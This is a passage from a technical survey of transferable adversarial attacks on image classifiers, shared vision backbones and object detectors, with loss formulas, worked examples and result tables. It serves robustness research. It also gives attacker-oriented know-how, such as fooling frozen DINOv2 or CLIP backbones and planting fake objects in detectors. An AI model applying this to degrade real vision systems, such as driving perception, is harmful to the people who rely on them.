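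Gao and colleagues treat DETR as a ViT-based model, but the perturbation may do much of its damage in DETR's convolutional backbone. *Corrupting Attention* found that attacks on DETR's own encoder are even stronger.

### When many systems share one frozen backbone

In all the attacks so far, the source and target models have different weights, but the two can also share weights. Many developers now build on a vision foundation model, such as DINOv2 or CLIP. These are large networks trained on broad collections of images, and their features are useful for many tasks. A developer can download such a model, keep its weights frozen, and train only a small head for a specific task.

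An attacker can download the same backbone the target uses. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the public encoder but no access to the task it serves. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) makes a similar assumption for video models. The simplest such attack is the "backbone attack" in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which starts from a random perturbation and uses PGD to move the backbone's features as far as possible from their clean values.

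These attacks are black-box only with respect to the head. The source and target compute identical features before the head, so a perturbation that ruins the source's features will also ruin the target's. Experiments still need to test whether the target's head can produce correct outputs from the damaged features.

Mostly it can't, according to Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Their loss is the cosine between the clean and the perturbed features, which the attacker minimises, after subtracting the mean feature vector μ of a set of training images from both:

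$$L = \cos\big(f(x') - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big)$$

The subtraction matters if the features of all images lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Suppose μ = (10, 0), and the attack moves the features from (11, 1) to (9, −1). The plain cosine is still 0.98, so the features seem almost unchanged. After subtracting μ, the vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the cosine is −1. In practice the gain was small. Centring lowered accuracy under attack by 0.2 to 3 points on four models. The published algorithm starts at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, as TransRPN's is.

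Pulfer and colleagues kept the perturbations fairly small, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a root mean square change of about 2.6 grey levels. They froze the small version of DINOv2, trained a classification head and a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC, and compared the feature loss with losses on each head's output. The feature loss used either the patch tokens or the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image.

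| Loss | Classification, accuracy | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Features, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Features, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Output of the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation model | 40.6 | 9.2 |

An attack on the patch tokens is almost as strong on each task as an attack designed for that task. Pulfer and colleagues stress that attacks using the output losses transfer less well to other tasks. This is true of the segmentation loss, which leaves the classifier with a score of 40.6. But the classification loss hurt segmentation nearly as much as the class-token attack did, presumably because it damages backbone features that both heads need.

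The damage extended to other frozen backbones and tasks. For image retrieval with the small DINOv2, mean average precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6. CLIP's accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with text fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. PaliGemma, which combines a vision encoder called SigLIP with a language model, fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on open questions about images. Pulfer and colleagues computed that attack without having to run the much larger language model. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that a developer can't use adversarial training to make PaliGemma's frozen encoder more robust without retraining the whole system.

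Unlike Lu and colleagues, Pulfer and colleagues did best by attacking the last layer. When they attacked the patch tokens of the small DINOv2, classifier accuracy fell to 0.1% with layer 12, the last, compared with 18.7% with layer 3 and 72.6% with layer 5. They have no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers are weaker. The last layer's advantage is easier to explain, because the heads take its output directly as input. This advantage would probably not carry over to a separately trained target, whose last layer computes something different.

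### Fine-tuning the backbone

Developers often adapt the backbone to their task, so the source and target weights differ. Pulfer and colleagues tested two ways of adapting it, using three public backbones and a dataset of ten easy ImageNet classes. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. The table gives accuracy under the feature attack, computed on the original public backbone.

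| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA barely weakened the attack, but full fine-tuning removed most of its effect. Attacking an output loss was slightly more effective against the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN models, leaving them at 77.1 and 75.7.

Pulfer and colleagues did not test any detectors. A detector that trains a head on a frozen DINOv2 is probably about as vulnerable as their segmentation model. But most detectors in this literature, including Faster R-CNN and DETR, update the pretrained backbone during training, which makes them more like the case in the last column. Naseer and colleagues, and later Lu and colleagues, still badly degraded such detectors with attacks crafted on ordinary classifiers, but they let every pixel change by up to 16 grey levels, much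 more than Pulfer and colleagues did.

### Attacking attention in a shared backbone

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, asked whether an attacker should damage the features themselves or the attention that produces them. Each attention head in a ViT computes a matrix A, in which row r lists how much weight token r gives to every token c. With N tokens including the class token, which the loss leaves out, the attacker minimises

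$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c} A^{\text{clean}}_{h,r,c}\,A^{\text{adv}}_{h,r,c}$$

over the heads h of the last layer. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens in the clean image. Its contribution to the inner sum is then 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the perturbation reverses the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this falls to 0.18. The loss pushes each token to look where it previously looked least.

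Silva and colleagues combined this with an embedding loss, the distance between the clean and perturbed output vectors, and rebalanced the two at every step. Their printed formula would minimise that distance and so undo the attack, but the text and results make clear that they meant to increase it.

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), attacked only the output vectors of DINO and DINOv2, so Silva and colleagues could see what attention adds to the attack. The segmentation and depth models below use the small DINOv2, and the captions come from BLIP-2, which has a CLIP encoder. The budget was 8. For depth, a higher error means a stronger attack.

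| Task | Clean | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Both | Loss on the task's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Depth, error | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.60 |
| Captions, CIDEr score | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | |

The attention loss was stronger on all three tasks, though only slightly on depth. The embedding loss was stronger on classification. With a budget of 2, it fooled a ViT-B/16 on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for the attention loss. Silva and colleagues suggest that tasks which depend on spatial detail suffer more from damaged attention, while classification depends on the overall summary of the image. Detection needs both spatial detail and correct classes, so the combined loss would be a sensible choice, but they didn't test any detectors.

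### Changing to a different backbone

These attacks mostly fail when the target uses another backbone. Silva and colleagues attacked a CLIP model with a ViT backbone on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. The model failed to rank a correct caption first for 99.14% of the perturbed images. Perturbations computed on this model had a success rate of only 2.40% on ALBEF, 5.53% on TCL and 6.39% on a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 backbone.

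Pulfer and colleagues found the same among 18 foundation models. At 40 decibels, transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but still unreliable. They then tried better optimisers and a larger perturbation, with a root mean square change of about 6.4 grey levels, using iBOT as the source model. The figures are the accuracy left under attack.

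| Optimiser and loss | iBOT (source) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, features | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD, output | 5.5 | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM, features | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| MI-FGSM, output | 5.5 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA, features | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA, output | 2.5 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

Each pair of rows changes only the loss, so this is close to a clean test of the loss, which most papers lack. With PGD and MI-FGSM, the output loss transferred better to all three targets, even though the feature loss was stronger on the source. With SIA, which applies different random transformations to different blocks of the image, the feature loss was ahead by about 3 or 4 points. Changing the optimiser had a far larger effect than changing the loss. The comparison favours the output loss in one respect, because the source and target heads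 both classify.

DINOv2 was the hardest target in every row. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found the same with classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, each built on a frozen backbone. Perturbations transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time, but succeeded against DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time. Perturbations from DINOv2 fooled the CLIP model 31% of the time and the Swin model 28%. A backbone that resists other models' perturbations can therefore still be useful for attacking those models.

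## Choosing which features to damage, and in which direction

An attacker can change a feature map greatly without changing the model's answer. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested the 2018 feature-distance attack of Naseer and colleagues (called NRDM there) on image classifiers. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was the source model, NRDM failed to fool that same model on 23% of the images. MI-FGSM, which raises the classification loss, failed on less than 1%.

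For example, suppose a layer outputs two features for the street photograph, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to legs. The later layers compute the score for "car" as 0.8 times the wheel feature minus 0.6 times the leg feature. The clean features are (9, 2), so the score is 6. If a perturbation adds (6, 8), both features change a lot but the score stays at 6. If it adds (8, 6), the score rises to 8.8. A loss that only measures how far the features move rewards both changes.

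Researchers working on classifiers have tried to fix this by pushing the features in a direction known to be harmful or by weighting each feature by how much the prediction depends on it.

### Pulling features towards another image

The Activation Attack takes its direction from a picture of something else. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, changed a picture of a dog, for instance, until its features at one layer resembled those of a plane. With xₜ for the picture of the plane, the attacker minimises

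$$J_{\text{AA}}(x') = \lVert F(x') - F(x_t)\rVert_2$$

using MI-FGSM's momentum rule for ten steps. The attack needs no random start, because the two pictures' features already differ.

For each image, Inkawhich and colleagues drew a wrong class at random. They kept a small library of pictures of every class and chose the picture from the wrong class whose features were farthest from the attacked image's. Apart from this search, a step takes no more computation than in an ordinary attack.

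Besides shared features, the attack requires "plane" to lie in roughly the same direction from "dog" in both models' feature spaces. This seems to hold on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. With a perturbation budget of about 18, perturbations from a DenseNet-121 made a ResNet-50 misclassify 91.42% of the images, which is about the error rate of random guessing. The ResNet classified images as the intended wrong class 32.6 percentage points more often than under a targeted version of MI-FGSM.

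The gain in errors of any kind was smaller, at 7.4 points over the best baseline, and this slightly overstates the advantage because the baselines also aimed at one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. An untargeted MI-FGSM might have done better on this measure.

The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but Inkawhich and colleagues found the same pattern across layers for every target model they used. An attacker could therefore pick the layer by testing on any second model they have.

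### Enlarging the effect of a first attack

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) doesn't need a second picture. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, took the direction from an ordinary attack on the source model. The attacker first runs, say, ten steps of I-FGSM and gets a perturbed image x₁. The resulting feature change, v = F(x₁) − F(x), serves as a guide. The attacker then starts again from the clean image and raises

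$$J_{\text{ILA}}(x') = \big(F(x') - F(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Huang and colleagues reason that the first attack's perturbation can't get larger, because it has to stay within its pixel budget. But that budget doesn't limit how far the features move, so another perturbation of the same size may move them further in the same direction.

Suppose the first attack on the street photograph changes the two features by v = (−3, 4), which weakens the wheels and strengthens the legs. Here are three changes that a second attack might achieve within the same pixel budget:

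| Feature change | Squared length | Dot product with v | "Car" score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack: (−3, 4) | 25 | 25 | 1.2 |
| A: (−6, 8) | 100 | 50 | −3.6 |
| B: (−2, 12) | 148 | 54 | −2.8 |
| C: (8, 6) | 100 | 0 | 8.8 |

The projection is the dot product divided by the length of v, which is 5, and it measures how far the change goes in v's direction. It is 10 for A, 10.8 for B and 0 for C. A distance loss gives A and C the same score even though C makes the car more obvious, while ILA gives C a score of 0.

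To keep the test fair, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of the original attack with ten steps of that attack followed by ten of ILA. On CIFAR-10, with MI-FGSM as the original attack and a ResNet-18 as the source model, ILA lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7%. Accuracy on the source model rose from 5.7% to 11.3%, so the attack transferred better but was weaker on the source model.

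ILA helped more on ImageNet when it started from DIM, the attack with random resizing. With Inception v3 as the source model, it cut Inception v4's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%. It also strengthened TAP, an attack that already maximises feature distance over all layers, but accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 16.3%.

The attacker can choose the layer using only the source model. They run ILA on each candidate layer and measure, at every layer of the network, how much larger the feature change is than after the first attack. In each run, this increase tends to peak at some layer, and the latest candidate layer that still produces a peak was usually the best for transfer, or close to it.

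### The fault in working in two stages

ILA scores B above A in the table because B has the larger projection, but A does more damage. B has drifted from the first attack's direction, v, and its cosine with v is only 0.89. The second stage never checks whether a change still fools the classifier, so nothing corrects the drift.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found the same fault in real networks. They used two VGG-19 classifiers with identical early layers, so both computed the same features. Among feature changes with similar projections onto v, those that deviated more from the direction of v did less damage to the second network. ILA's changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with v and did less damage than smaller changes exactly along v.

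Their alternative, Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD), needs only one stage. Let g be the layers after the chosen one and ℓ the classification loss. The attacker raises

$$J_{\text{ILPD}}(x') = \ell\Big(g\big(F(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(F(x') - F(x))\big)\Big)$$

where γ is greater than 1. At each step, the later layers get a mixture of the clean and the perturbed features, in which only a fraction 1/γ of the change survives. If this weakened change already fools the source model, the full change goes γ times as far in the same direction. That gives it some margin when another model reacts less strongly.

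With γ = 2, ILPD would test A as (−3, 4) and B as (−1, 6). The car scores would be 1.2 for A and 1.6 for B, so the attacker would choose A. Li and colleagues mostly used γ between 2 and 10. ILPD adds little computation, because the attacker computes the clean features once and reuses them.

Li and colleagues give another reason why the decay helps. After a few steps of an ordinary attack, the source model is badly wrong while the target is still mostly right, and the two models' gradients become less aligned. Weakening the feature change keeps the source's predictions closer to the target's. On ten pairs of VGG-19 models, this kept the gradients better aligned, but ILPD's success rate after 100 steps was only 4 points above I-FGSM's. In their main tests, ILPD beat the best earlier methods by an average of 10.07 points on ImageNet and 3.88 on CIFAR-10.

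ILPD is an awkward case for the shared-feature hypothesis because it works on intermediate features, but J is still the classification loss. In the terms used for detectors, it is an output loss with an altered forward pass. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for feature losses than the name "intermediate-level" suggests.

### Weighting features by importance

If the attacker knew how much the prediction depended on each feature, they could lower the features that support the right answer and raise those that count against it. The earlier Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) estimates this dependence from the strength of each response, though a strong response isn't always important to the prediction. It suppresses features above the average and strengthens those below it, much as Dispersion Reduction flattens the feature map.

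The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), from Wang and colleagues, uses gradients instead. Let s be the classifier's score for the true label. The gradient of s with respect to the feature map gives the importance of every feature, but on a single image it is noisy and partly specific to the source model. FIA therefore averages it over N copies of the image, each with a different random set of pixels blacked out:

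$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_{F}\, s(x \odot M_n), \qquad J_{\text{FIA}}(x') = \sum_j w_j\,F_j(x')$$

Mₙ is the mask for copy n, and C scales w to length 1. Evidence for the object should survive most masks, while accidental details vary between masks and partly cancel in the average. The attacker computes w once, which takes N extra gradient computations per image, then keeps it fixed while lowering J with MI-FGSM.

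In the street example, w would be (0.8, −0.6). Lowering J then means lowering the wheel feature and raising the leg feature.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, pointed out that a gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose the score equals a feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the feature's value is 3, the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. As the feature rises from 0 to 3 along this path, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by the feature's total change of 3 gives 1, the whole score.

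The exact calculation needs the gradient of every feature with respect to the pixels, which Zhang and colleagues put at nearly a million gradient computations for each point on the path. They avoid this by assuming that, along the path, changes in how the pixels affect a feature are uncorrelated with changes in how that feature affects the score. The attribution of feature j then becomes

$$A_j \approx \big(F_j(x') - F_j(b)\big)\,w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_j}\Big(b + \tfrac{m}{n}(x-b)\Big)$$

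and the attacker lowers the sum of all Aⱼ. Zhang and colleagues used n = 30, which costs 30 gradient computations before the attack begins, compared with ten for the attack itself.

Neither weighting positive and negative attributions differently nor stretching or compressing large values helped, so the recommended version of NAA uses the plain sum. That makes it very similar to FIA. The black image's features are constant, so they don't affect the gradient, and the two losses differ only in w. FIA computes w by averaging the gradient over copies of the image with missing pixels, while NAA uses copies that range from nearly black to full brightness.

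ILA has the same form, with v in place of −w. All three methods fix one vector in advance and push the feature map along it, so the "direction" and "importance" methods differ mostly in motivation.

### What the original tests found

Zhang and colleagues compared five losses using the same source model, a budget of 16, ten steps and momentum. The success rates below are for ImageNet images with Inception v3 as the source. "Adversarial training" in the last column means the model was trained on perturbed images.

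| Loss | Inception v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss (MI-FGSM) | 41.1 | 32.7 | 19.3 |
| Feature distance (NRDM) | 61.3 | 50.8 | 18.7 |
| FDA | 42.9 | 35.4 | 12.2 |
| FIA | 83.2 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 77.1 | 62.7 |

Plain feature distance beats the classification loss by about 20 points on the two ordinary classifiers, and weighting the features well adds at least another 20. NAA beats FIA by a small margin on Inception v4 and a larger one on the adversarially trained model.

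However, the case for plain feature distance depends on the source model. In Wang and colleagues' 2021 tests, MI-FGSM transferred better than NRDM to all six targets when the source was VGG-16. On Inception v3, for instance, MI-FGSM succeeded on 80.3% of the images, NRDM on 73.6% and FIA on 95.7%. Feature attacks on detectors have also often done best with VGG-16 as the source, so they might have gained from better feature weights.

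### The ranking in 2026

Each of these methods performed best in its own paper's comparison. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the February 2026 benchmark, tested more than a hundred attacks under a common protocol. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source model, with 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The feature methods used MI-FGSM's update rule unless they had their own.

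The benchmark also includes two successors to FIA. The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) computes its weights from the intermediate images that an iterative attack produces.

The success rates in the table are averages over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). DIM and SIA keep the classification loss and transform the image at each step.

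| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 |
| ILA | 55.6 | 25.1 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 52.2 |
| SIA | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 |

ILA, FIA and NAA barely improve on MI-FGSM, and DIM beats all three. Against ViT alone, ILA and FIA did slightly worse than MI-FGSM (12.8% and 12.6%, compared with 14.5%), while ILPD reached 44.6%. ILPD's advantage over the two-stage ILA is even larger on transformers than on convolutional networks.

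The choice of weights strongly affects how well an attack works. By the benchmark's description, RPA is essentially FIA with a different kind of mask, yet its success rate on transformers is more than double FIA's. Masking patches may be a better test of which evidence is robust than masking single pixels, because a classifier can easily fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours. BFA, the strongest method in the table on convolutional networks, combines the two approaches by taking its importance weights from the course of an attack.

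These figures are much lower than the earlier ones. FIA led MI-FGSM by 28 points in 2021, with ResNet-152 as the source and Inception v3 as the target, but it leads by less than 3 points in the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the source. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) reported an average success rate of 87.45% for ILA with the same budget of 16, and 88.57% for a variant that finds the direction by ridge regression.

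Part of the drop may come from the benchmark's settings. In the benchmark, NAA fooled its source model, ResNet-50, on only 84.7% of the images, whereas in its own 2022 paper it fooled each of its four source models on at least 93%. A feature attack that is weak on its own source may be using the wrong layer. The benchmark also recommends newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. If its own tests used those weights, its results would be hard to compare with older ones. The low ranks of ILA, FIA and NAA therefore show that these attacks are sensitive to their settings, which also matters to an attacker, but they don't prove that well-tuned versions would be weak.

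The benchmark recommends not ranking losses directly against image transformations, because an attacker can combine the two. In 2021, for example, Wang and colleagues raised FIA's success rate on Inception v4 from 83.5% to 87.8% by adding random resizing and another published technique.

None of this necessarily carries over to targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class. In the benchmark's targeted tests, ILPD succeeded on at most 1.6% of images against any of the seven undefended target models. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes in features from other clean images, reached 54.2% on VGG-16.

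### From one label to many objects

All of these success rates come from classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. FIA and NAA also compute their feature weights from the score of a single label, which suits a picture with one main object. A street photograph may contain a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and an attacker who wants to make a detector miss everything has to hide all three. An attack can score well on ImageNet despite this problem.

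Suppose the attacker computes the weights for "car". Features that respond to the traffic light may get weights near zero, so damaging them barely changes the loss. The pedestrian's leg feature has a weight of −0.6 because legs count against "car", so the attack strengthens it. A detector that looks for every object at once might then find the pedestrian more easily.

If a large car in the foreground is already enough for the classifier to predict "car", a small one in the distance adds little to the score and gets small weights, but the detector still has to find both. A class score also doesn't depend much on exactly where an object ends, so the weights may miss features that a detector uses to place its boxes.

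An attacker whose source model is a detector can instead compute weights from all the objects it finds, for example from its region proposals. The methods based on a direction look easier to adapt. ILA could take v from an attack on a detector's whole training loss, which covers every object, and ILPD could use that loss in place of ℓ. The Activation Attack could move the features of a busy street towards those of an empty one. But a large car takes up far more of the feature map than a distant pedestrian, so an attack that uses a single distance or dot product over the whole map might use most of the allowed pixel change on the car.

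## Using the location of objects to steer a feature attack

A plain feature loss gives the sky above a street the same weight as the cars in it. An attacker who has a detector can use its boxes to focus the attack on objects. One way is to weight the loss so that damage to object features counts for more, while still allowing any pixel in the image to change. Another is to change only the pixels on the objects. The two methods can have different effects, because a feature on an object also depends on pixels outside it, but papers often treat them as the same idea.

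### Weighting features by region proposals

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which trains a generator network to turn a clean image into an attacked one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to notice.

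The generator's loss has four terms. The first rewards it for fooling the discriminator, and the second for staying close to the clean image. The third is DAG's loss, which gives region proposals wrong labels. The fourth is a feature loss:

$$L_{\text{fea}} = \sum_{m} \lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\rVert_2$$

X_m is the attacked image's feature map at layer m, and R_m is a random map that stays fixed throughout training. The symbol ∘ means multiplication position by position. Lowering the loss pulls the features towards a meaningless pattern. Wei and colleagues used one layer from each of VGG-16's third and fourth blocks.

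The weights A_m come from the 300 region proposals with the highest scores. For each pixel, the attacker adds up the scores of these proposals that cover it and divides by 300. The attacker then maps the result onto the grid of layer m.

Suppose three proposals cover a pixel at the edge of the road, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The pixel's weight is 2.1/300 = 0.007. In the middle of the nearby car, 60 proposals with an average score of 0.7 might overlap, which gives a weight of 42/300 = 0.14, or 20 times as much. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature scales with the square of that feature's weight, so at the same distance from the random map, the gradient is 400 times as large for the car's features as for those at the edge of the road.

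The weights therefore remove most of the background from the loss, but they don't treat objects equally. If only 15 proposals with the same average score cover a distant pedestrian, its weight is 0.035, and the pull on its features is a sixteenth of the pull on the car's. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* similarly criticises earlier attacks for concentrating on objects with many proposals and neglecting the rest.

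### What UEA's test shows

Wei and colleagues trained the generator against a Faster R-CNN on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and tested it on the 4,952 test images. They also tested it against SSD300, a one-stage detector that they had not used in training. UEA and DAG both lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.70 to 0.05. But UEA also lowered SSD300's mAP from 0.68 to 0.20, while DAG lowered it only to 0.64.

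UEA took 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 for DAG, because a trained generator needs one pass. That figure doesn't include training, and the attacker has to train a new generator for each source detector or dataset. The speed matters most for video, where the attacker may need to change every frame. On the ImageNet VID video dataset, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300's from 0.50 to 0.06.

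Both detectors use a VGG-16 backbone, so the test shows that UEA transfers from a two-stage detector to a one-stage one, but not that it transfers between backbones. Wei and colleagues reasoned that attacking the features of a shared network should hurt both detectors. They mention a ResNet-101 detector but didn't test one.

Wei and colleagues' ablation supports the feature loss. When they trained a generator with DAG's loss but without the feature loss, it still defeated Faster R-CNN but did much less damage to SSD300. Since both versions use a generator, the generator alone can't explain the transfer. However, they didn't test the feature loss with equal weights everywhere, so the ablation doesn't show whether the proposals help. TransRPN's results suggest that the proposals help modestly at best, since its loss has no object weights and it still lowered the same kind of SSD to 0.26.

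### Suppressing the evidence for a detection

UEA's weights show where the detector finds objects, but not which pixels led to each detection. In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a map of those pixels directly. They observed that detectors with different architectures produce similar maps for the same picture, so they expected an attack on one detector's map to disrupt the others too.

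Their attack, RAD, computes the map by layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with an amount of "relevance" at the chosen outputs and passes it back through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For layers with non-negative activations a and positive weights w⁺, the rule is

$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^{+}_{n,m}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^{+}_{n',m}}\, R_m^{(l+1)}$$

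Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and two inputs, with activations of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and 1. The inputs contributed 2 and 1, so they receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives the relevance map. Chen and colleagues extended an existing version of this method for classifiers so that one map covers the 20 most confident boxes, then changed the image to suppress that map.

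The paper gives the relevance map itself as the loss and doesn't explain how to reduce it to a single number. Simply adding up the pixels would defeat the purpose, because the rule only divides relevance, as in the example, where 0.4 and 0.2 still add up to 0.6. The sum would equal the total relevance at the output, so the loss would depend only on the detector's scores. The implementation presumably does something else, such as summing absolute values.

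### Where RAD's advantage comes from

Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on YOLOv3 with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and tested them on eight other detectors using all 5,000 COCO validation images. The table shows the mAP of four of these detectors and the average over all eight. Two rows show results for variants of RAD without its final optimisation technique.

| Attack | SSD512 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | EfficientDet | Average of eight |
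|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 53.9 | 42.4 |
| Resizing and random noise | 24.9 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 48.6 | 35.2 |
| RAD on box sizes | 26.0 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 47.8 | 36.0 |
| DAG | 20.8 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| Generator trained on a classifier | 16.4 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| RAD on class scores | 18.1 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| Full RAD | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 21.1 |

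Full RAD transferred best to all eight detectors. It more than halved the scores of six, although Chen and colleagues say it did so for all eight. EfficientDet lost about 35% of its score, and Hybrid Task Cascade, a segmentation model, lost just under half. RAD removed 21 points on average, but shrinking the images and adding noise was enough to remove 7.

This comparison is fairer to DAG than most. Chen and colleagues considered DAG's usual perturbations too small for a fair test, so they replaced its tiny updates with RAD's update rule. The modified DAG reduced the average target's score by about 35%. This is further evidence that DAG's original perturbations transferred poorly partly because they were so small.

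RAD beats DAG by 6.4 points, but only 2.5 of them come from attacking relevance. The other 3.9 come from averaging the gradient over copies of the image with repeatedly halved pixel values, a technique that wasn't used with DAG. It might not have helped DAG, since it slightly weakened plain PGD in the same experiments.

The starting point for the relevance matters more than either. When Chen and colleagues started from the boxes' sizes instead of their class scores, the attack transferred no better than noise, so disrupting a relevance map doesn't guarantee transfer. They suggest that class scores work better because detectors generally build on a pretrained classifier. The generator's row fits this explanation. The perturbation generator was trained on paintings against an Inception v3 classifier, without information about object locations, and still came within 1.5 points of RAD started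 from class scores.

RAD also worked less well from sources other than YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN scored 17.0 on perturbations from YOLOv3, 25.7 on those from RetinaNet, and 26.5 on those from Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN was the worst source even though it has the same ResNeXt-101 backbone as Faster R-CNN.

The segmentation results rank the source models in the opposite order. Cascade Mask R-CNN's mask score fell from 39.4 to 18.6 with YOLOv3 as the source, and to 11.1 with Mask R-CNN. Its box scores were 22.3 with YOLOv3 and 33.1 with Mask R-CNN. The model draws each mask inside a box it has found, so it is hard to explain why the box score would be so much higher than the mask score with one source and not the other. The two sets of results may come from different settings, and the ranking of the sources is uncertain.

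### Planting an object that isn't there

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, used object locations for the opposite purpose. Their targeted feature-space attack (TFA) makes a detector report an object that isn't in the picture. The attacker chooses a second picture, the guide, that contains the object, say a dog. The attacker then pulls the features of the victim image towards the dog's:

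$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i}\big\lVert\, w_i^{c}\; w_i^{s}\circ (v_i^{\text{adv}} - v_i^{g})\,\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here vᵢ is channel i of the feature map for the attacked image or the guide, and H and W are the map's height and width. The class weight wᵢᶜ is the average gradient of the "dog" score with respect to channel i, with negative values set to zero. It plays the same role as the importance weights in attacks on classifiers. The spatial weight wᵢˢ is the guide's own feature map, also with negative values set to zero, because features usually respond more strongly on objects than on background.

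Suppose one channel of the guide image's features has a value of 4 on the dog and 1 on the grass behind it, and the victim image has 0 at both positions. The spatial weight raises the dog's contribution to the loss from 16 to 256 and leaves the grass's at 1, so the attack concentrates on copying the dog. Where the guide's feature is zero, the weight is also zero, and the victim image's feature there does not affect the loss. This may be why the attack can add an object without removing those already present.

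Zhang and colleagues tried to plant eight kinds of object in each of 1,000 COCO images and six kinds in each of 1,000 images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. They used 80 steps and a budget of 16, and counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported the chosen object with a confidence of at least 0.5. They compared TFA with TOG and CAA, two attacks on the detector's output that they adapted to the task.

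| Detector and dataset | TOG | CAA | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.2 | 21.6 | 42.1 |
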